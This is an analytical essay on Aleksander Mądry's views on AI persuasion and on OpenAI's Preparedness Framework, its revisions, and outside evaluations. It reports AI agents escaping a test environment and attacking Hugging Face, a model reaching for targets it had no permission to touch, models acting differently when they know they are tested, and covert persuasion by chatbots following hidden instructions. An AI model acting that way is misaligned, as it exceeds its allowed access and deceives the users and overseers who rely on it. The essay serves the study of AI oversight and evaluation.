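### "Merely mimics reasoning"

As part of AI literacy, Mądry wanted people to understand that AI "merely mimics reasoning", and added "at least as of now". The qualification was wise, given what AI later did in mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days under one researcher. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

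A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from what came before, so the reasoning in a checked proof is valid whatever happened inside the model. Any difference between how the model and a mathematician work is therefore no reason to doubt the conclusion. Hiring decisions have no such checker. Mądry's warning about asking a chatbot to justify itself applies whether or not the chatbot can reason, because people who reason well also misreport their motives.

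### Testing the AI friend

Mądry cited no experiments on whether an AI friend could change anyone's politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a similar question in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group had a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second had an ordinary chatbot. The third had the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

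The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. This counts against Mądry's scenario, though the test did not quite match it. The chatbot waited for the topic to come up, while the supposed human friend in his scenario would raise it, and people may trust such a friend more than a chatbot.

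Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied open persuasion in 18,978 conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Elite debaters, who had prepared and could earn bonuses, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

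The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of its claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This may also explain why the covert chatbot did so poorly, since a passing remark in a chat about football leaves little room for evidence. Accuracy mattered less, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

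The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign would therefore have to keep talking to people. It would also have to find people willing to talk, whereas the study's participants had signed up for their conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes.

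Covert steering looks more dangerous when people ask for advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues with 233 people. Some consulted an AI advisor with a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, such as an inferior fitness tracker. The instruction raised the share who preferred a worse option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Most of them still called the advisor helpful. People rarely have firm views about fitness trackers, so Mądry's product endorsements may be a bigger threat than his friend's political remarks.

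There is little evidence about AI persuasion outside experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that US campaigns were trying out AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no sign that the persuasive power measured in studies was having a real-world effect. This is somewhat reassuring, but a successful covert campaign would be hard to detect. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyzes one that became public, a discontinued experiment in which University of Zurich researchers had AI agents argue with Reddit users who did not know they were talking to AI.

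### Labels, literacy and the law

Labeling messages as AI-generated has done little to protect people from AI persuasion. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*, reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Messages about public policy moved participants' views by almost 10 points regardless of whether the label named an AI or a human expert, although most participants believed the label. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people the chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues in the study, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also supports Mądry's literacy proposal, finding that even brief instruction helped.

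The European Union has gone furthest in turning Mądry's remedies into law. Article 50 of its AI Act, passed in 2024, requires chatbot providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Developers must put machine-readable marks in synthetic text, images, audio and video, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to start on August 2, 2026. They cover the labels he proposed and, in effect, the watermarks. But Article 50 does not require a chatbot to reveal that it is trying to persuade someone, the notice that worked in the experiment. Article 5 bans manipulative and deceptive techniques only where they cause significant harm or are likely to.

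Mądry told the Senate that, as far as he knew, campaigns run by disguised bots were legal. But a California law in force since 2019 bans using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule similar to the customer checks he had proposed, but narrower. It would have made cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule was aimed at people renting computing power, so it would not have covered someone who used an ordinary chatbot subscription to run a thousand fake friends.

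## The talks and interviews as head of Preparedness at OpenAI

In December 2023 Mądry explained his new job to three audiences in two weeks. He wrote a statement for a Senate forum on December 6, gave a talk to AI safety researchers a few days later, and spoke to Axios for an article published on December 18. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework the same day, which graded catastrophic risks and tied safeguards to the grades. The company defined catastrophic risks as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death for many people.

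### Three teams and four kinds of risk

In *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023), a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Mądry placed OpenAI's safety work on a spectrum. At one end, the Safety Systems team tried to stop "bad people" from exploiting the company's products. At the other, the Superalignment team worried about "bad AIs doing bad things to people". Preparedness covered the rest, which he described as "bad people doing bad things with AI".

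On this account, Safety Systems and Preparedness had almost the same job. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* distinguishes them more clearly. Safety Systems handled current products, Superalignment handled future systems more capable than people, and Preparedness tested the most powerful models while OpenAI was developing and releasing them. Preparedness had four people, including Mądry, who expected it to grow to 15 to 20.

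The team tracked four categories of risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four grades for each: low, medium, high and critical. The table gives the top two grades in simplified form.

| Category | "High" model | "Critical" model |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan, or finds valuable flaws in well-defended systems by itself | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all kinds of software, or invents and carries out new attacks given only a goal |
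| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Helps someone with basic training to create a threat, or an expert to develop a new one | Helps anyone to create a known threat, or an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one |
| Persuasion | Is as persuasive as a person who can sway a whole country | Can get almost anyone to act against their own interests |
| Model autonomy | Does open-ended research that is a significant step toward improving itself | Survives and copies itself with little help, escapes OpenAI's security, or does AI research entirely by itself |

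Model autonomy concerns what an AI might do by itself, so the phrase about bad people did not cover all of the team's work. OpenAI also admitted that its thresholds were speculative. Its sample scorecard used "X%" as a placeholder for test results.

### Why "not real yet" needs strong evidence

In his *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), Mądry wrote that he wanted to move the debate about catastrophe "beyond hypothetical scenarios" to measurements and forecasts. His main tool was the capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, which the team used to judge how much harm the model could enable. In one kind of test, some biology students work with a search engine and others also have GPT. If both groups do equally well at a task that matters for making a weapon, the result supports a grade of "low".

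He told the researchers that scenarios were "extremely useful" for widening the range of risks his team considered, but that the team then had to establish whether each risk was real or "not real yet". He added that anyone who said "not real yet" needed to be very confident.

Someone will probably notice a false alarm, because it leads to more tests and safeguards, but after false reassurance the company stops looking for the risk and can release the model.

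It is also harder to justify concluding that a model is safe. Suppose testers ask a model 100 times to break into a server, and it fails every time. Its true success rate could still be 3 percent, since a model with that rate would fail 100 times in a row about once in 20 such tests. A criminal who made 1,000 attempts could then expect about 30 successes. He might also find a better prompt than the testers did. OpenAI's framework includes a case like this, in which a new prompting technique leads the team to forecast a "critical" grade within six months.

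Mądry returned to the point at a business summit in 2024, in a conversation Forbes published on video. He said he worried most about assessments that found nothing troublesome. His biggest fear was groupthink, because people in the field talk to one another and come to agree on what the risks are. He thought AI would do something catastrophic one day, though he was working to prevent it. He expected that it would probably be "something completely different" from what people feared.

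His team therefore had a separate process for finding "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody had thought to track. It ran a public contest for ideas about catastrophic misuse, with $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best entries. OpenAI received hundreds of entries, and the winning ideas included setting off a financial crisis and interfering with patients' medication doses. But about 70 percent of entrants emphasized persuasion, a risk already on the company's list.

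### Learning from release

Mądry's other way of finding unknown risks was iterative deployment, which means carefully releasing successively stronger models to learn from how people use and misuse them. He told the senators that it also gave society time to prepare. He argued to the researchers that even very smart people "sitting in the room" would never think of some things the public would try.

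Iterative deployment is hard to reconcile with another of his principles, that safeguards should be ready in advance. He warned in the same talk that if OpenAI one day found a model doing "very bad stuff", it might be too late, because the harm might already have happened or someone might have stolen the model. Iterative deployment works for harms that start small and a company can correct, but nobody should wait for an engineered pandemic to learn how to prevent one. OpenAI later acknowledged in a footnote to its 2025 framework that new kinds of severe harm may need significant safeguards before they first occur.

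A company also can't learn from the public about a model it hasn't released. In the summer of 2026, AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This happened during an evaluation of the model's cybersecurity capabilities, so the evaluation itself led to the harm.

Mądry also wanted OpenAI to weigh benefits along with risks. In the abstract for *AI Preparedness*, a Princeton seminar in March 2024, he asked how to take full advantage of AI's opportunities as well as how to reduce its dangers. The framework, however, set the same limits on risk no matter how beneficial a model could be.

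### One model under the 2023 rules

Suppose OpenAI finished training a model in early 2024. The Preparedness team first tests it without safeguards, using prompts and extra training designed to bring out its most dangerous abilities. When given a detailed plan, the model carries out a whole cyberattack without further help, so its cybersecurity grade is "high". Its other grades are "low" or "medium", but one "high" is enough to trigger the limits.

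OpenAI must now tighten its security so that nobody can steal the model, and it can't release the model until safeguards bring the risk down to "medium". It trains the model to refuse hacking requests and offers the riskiest features only to trusted customers. The team then repeats its tests on the protected version, again using the best techniques it knows. The protected version only saves a professional hacker some time, so its grade after safeguards is "medium" and OpenAI may release it. If the grade had stayed at "high", OpenAI could have kept developing the model but not released it.

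A few months later, the team forecasts that the next model will reach "critical". OpenAI must stop making that model more capable until it has safeguards that will keep the risk at "high" or below, but it can continue work that makes the model safer. OpenAI also needs dependable evidence that the model won't begin a "critical" task unless someone explicitly tells it to.

The team sends its findings each month to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from across the company. The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides and need not consult it. The board receives the documents and can reverse the decision. It was doubtful how effective this power would be in practice, since the board had fired Altman in November 2023 and he had returned within days.

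Mądry told Axios that OpenAI's rules could be a model for regulation and that he hoped other companies would also "do some form of this." Anthropic had published a comparable policy three months earlier, and Meta later wrote one too. In September 2025, California passed a law, SB 53, that requires the largest AI developers to publish such frameworks and follow them, although each company still chooses its own thresholds.

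### The 2025 revision

In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework*, dropping the grades "low" and "medium" and with them the "medium" limit on release. It can now release a model with High capability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI no longer grades a model a second time by repeating the capability tests with safeguards in place, a method it now calls flawed. Instead, the Safety Advisory Group considers evidence about each safeguard, such as how often testers get past the model's refusals.

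This change is reasonable because a capability test can't measure, for instance, the effect of banning abusive customers. But the old rule gave outsiders a stated limit and a test to compare with it, whereas "sufficiently" depends on what the advisory group and the chief executive will accept. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly criticized the level of assurance and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

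The rule for Critical models became stricter on paper. OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards adequate at that level, which it had not yet done.

OpenAI also stopped using the framework to track persuasion, one of the dangers Mądry had described to a Senate subcommittee in June 2023. It argued that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions from society as a whole, but it kept its ban on using its products to manipulate political views. OpenAI also gave lower priority to safety drills, which Mądry had recommended so that everyone would know what to do in an emergency, and said it would test its safeguards continuously instead.

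Another new clause allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision as a whole split safety experts, some of whom praised the company for publishing it. The clause works against Mądry's hope that everyone would adopt such rules, because another company's refusal can now justify weaker safeguards at OpenAI.

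### The first "Critical" model

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical grade for Astra, a model it was developing. In 2025, it had written that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it conceded that it needed a broader approach than the current framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

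OpenAI confirmed the grade on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026), using the 2025 wording of the threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have appeared in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. This evidence is much closer to what Mądry had asked for than the blank scorecard of 2023.

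Before releasing Astra, OpenAI trained it to refuse more hacking requests and added monitors that check its reasoning and can stop a task. At first, OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers. In the same document, it judged that the risk was sufficiently minimized. Two days later it released the model broadly, as it announced in *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI had slowed development but not stopped it. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest training run until August 28. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. Because the company announced the Critical grade and its approval of the safeguards together, it could argue that the promised halt never took effect.

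Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI would have had to lower Astra's grade by two levels, from "critical" to "medium", before releasing it. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have succeeded, because OpenAI no longer grades models after applying safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83 percent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. They would still have to evade OpenAI's other filters and its account monitoring, so this figure alone doesn't show that the release was unsafe.

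OpenAI also built tests modeled on the Hugging Face attack, with tempting targets that the model had no permission to touch. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach them in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. Mądry told his team to second-guess results like this. One reason for doubt is that models can behave differently when they are aware of being tested, which Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behavior in AI, had found in joint work with OpenAI.

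### What became of the team

By the time OpenAI graded Astra, its Preparedness team either no longer existed or had changed considerably. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and gave its work to senior staff in existing teams, with different people in charge of biological and cyber risks. According to Constantin, the company described this as streamlining before a stock market listing.

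A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The newspaper and OpenAI largely agree that the work is now divided by subject, but disagree about whether the Preparedness team still exists.

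The arrangement may suit the three risks that OpenAI tracks, since each has an expert in charge, but it is less suited to Mądry's search for risks that don't fit any category. The spokesperson did not name a leader for that work, though someone may still be doing it.

### Who checks the advisory group

After Mądry's 2023 talk, an audience member objected that the Safety Advisory Group would consist only of OpenAI staff, who are a biased sample because they chose to work there. The questioner suggested bringing in auditors from universities or the wider safety field. Mądry called it a good point and said, "I really don't like groupthink." He replied that the group existed to guide internal decisions and would also hear from outsiders, and that OpenAI was helping to build a community of independent auditors, which was still small.

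His reply covered outsiders' advice but not their lack of a vote on releases. Outsiders also had limited freedom to publish. When the evaluation group METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol that June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the group's report.

Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On November 16, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert human control and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce,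 a research group, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

The terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give Apollo more freedom to publish than METR had in June. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can tell readers how any cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

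Mowshowitz and Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, both welcomed the program but thought it fell short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Von Arx pointed out that only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet existed for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

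Von Arx valued conversations with employees because "They tell you what you're missing". Mądry wanted outside views for the same reason. The assessors can now look for what OpenAI has missed and publish much of what they find, but the company's leadership still decides whether to release a model.
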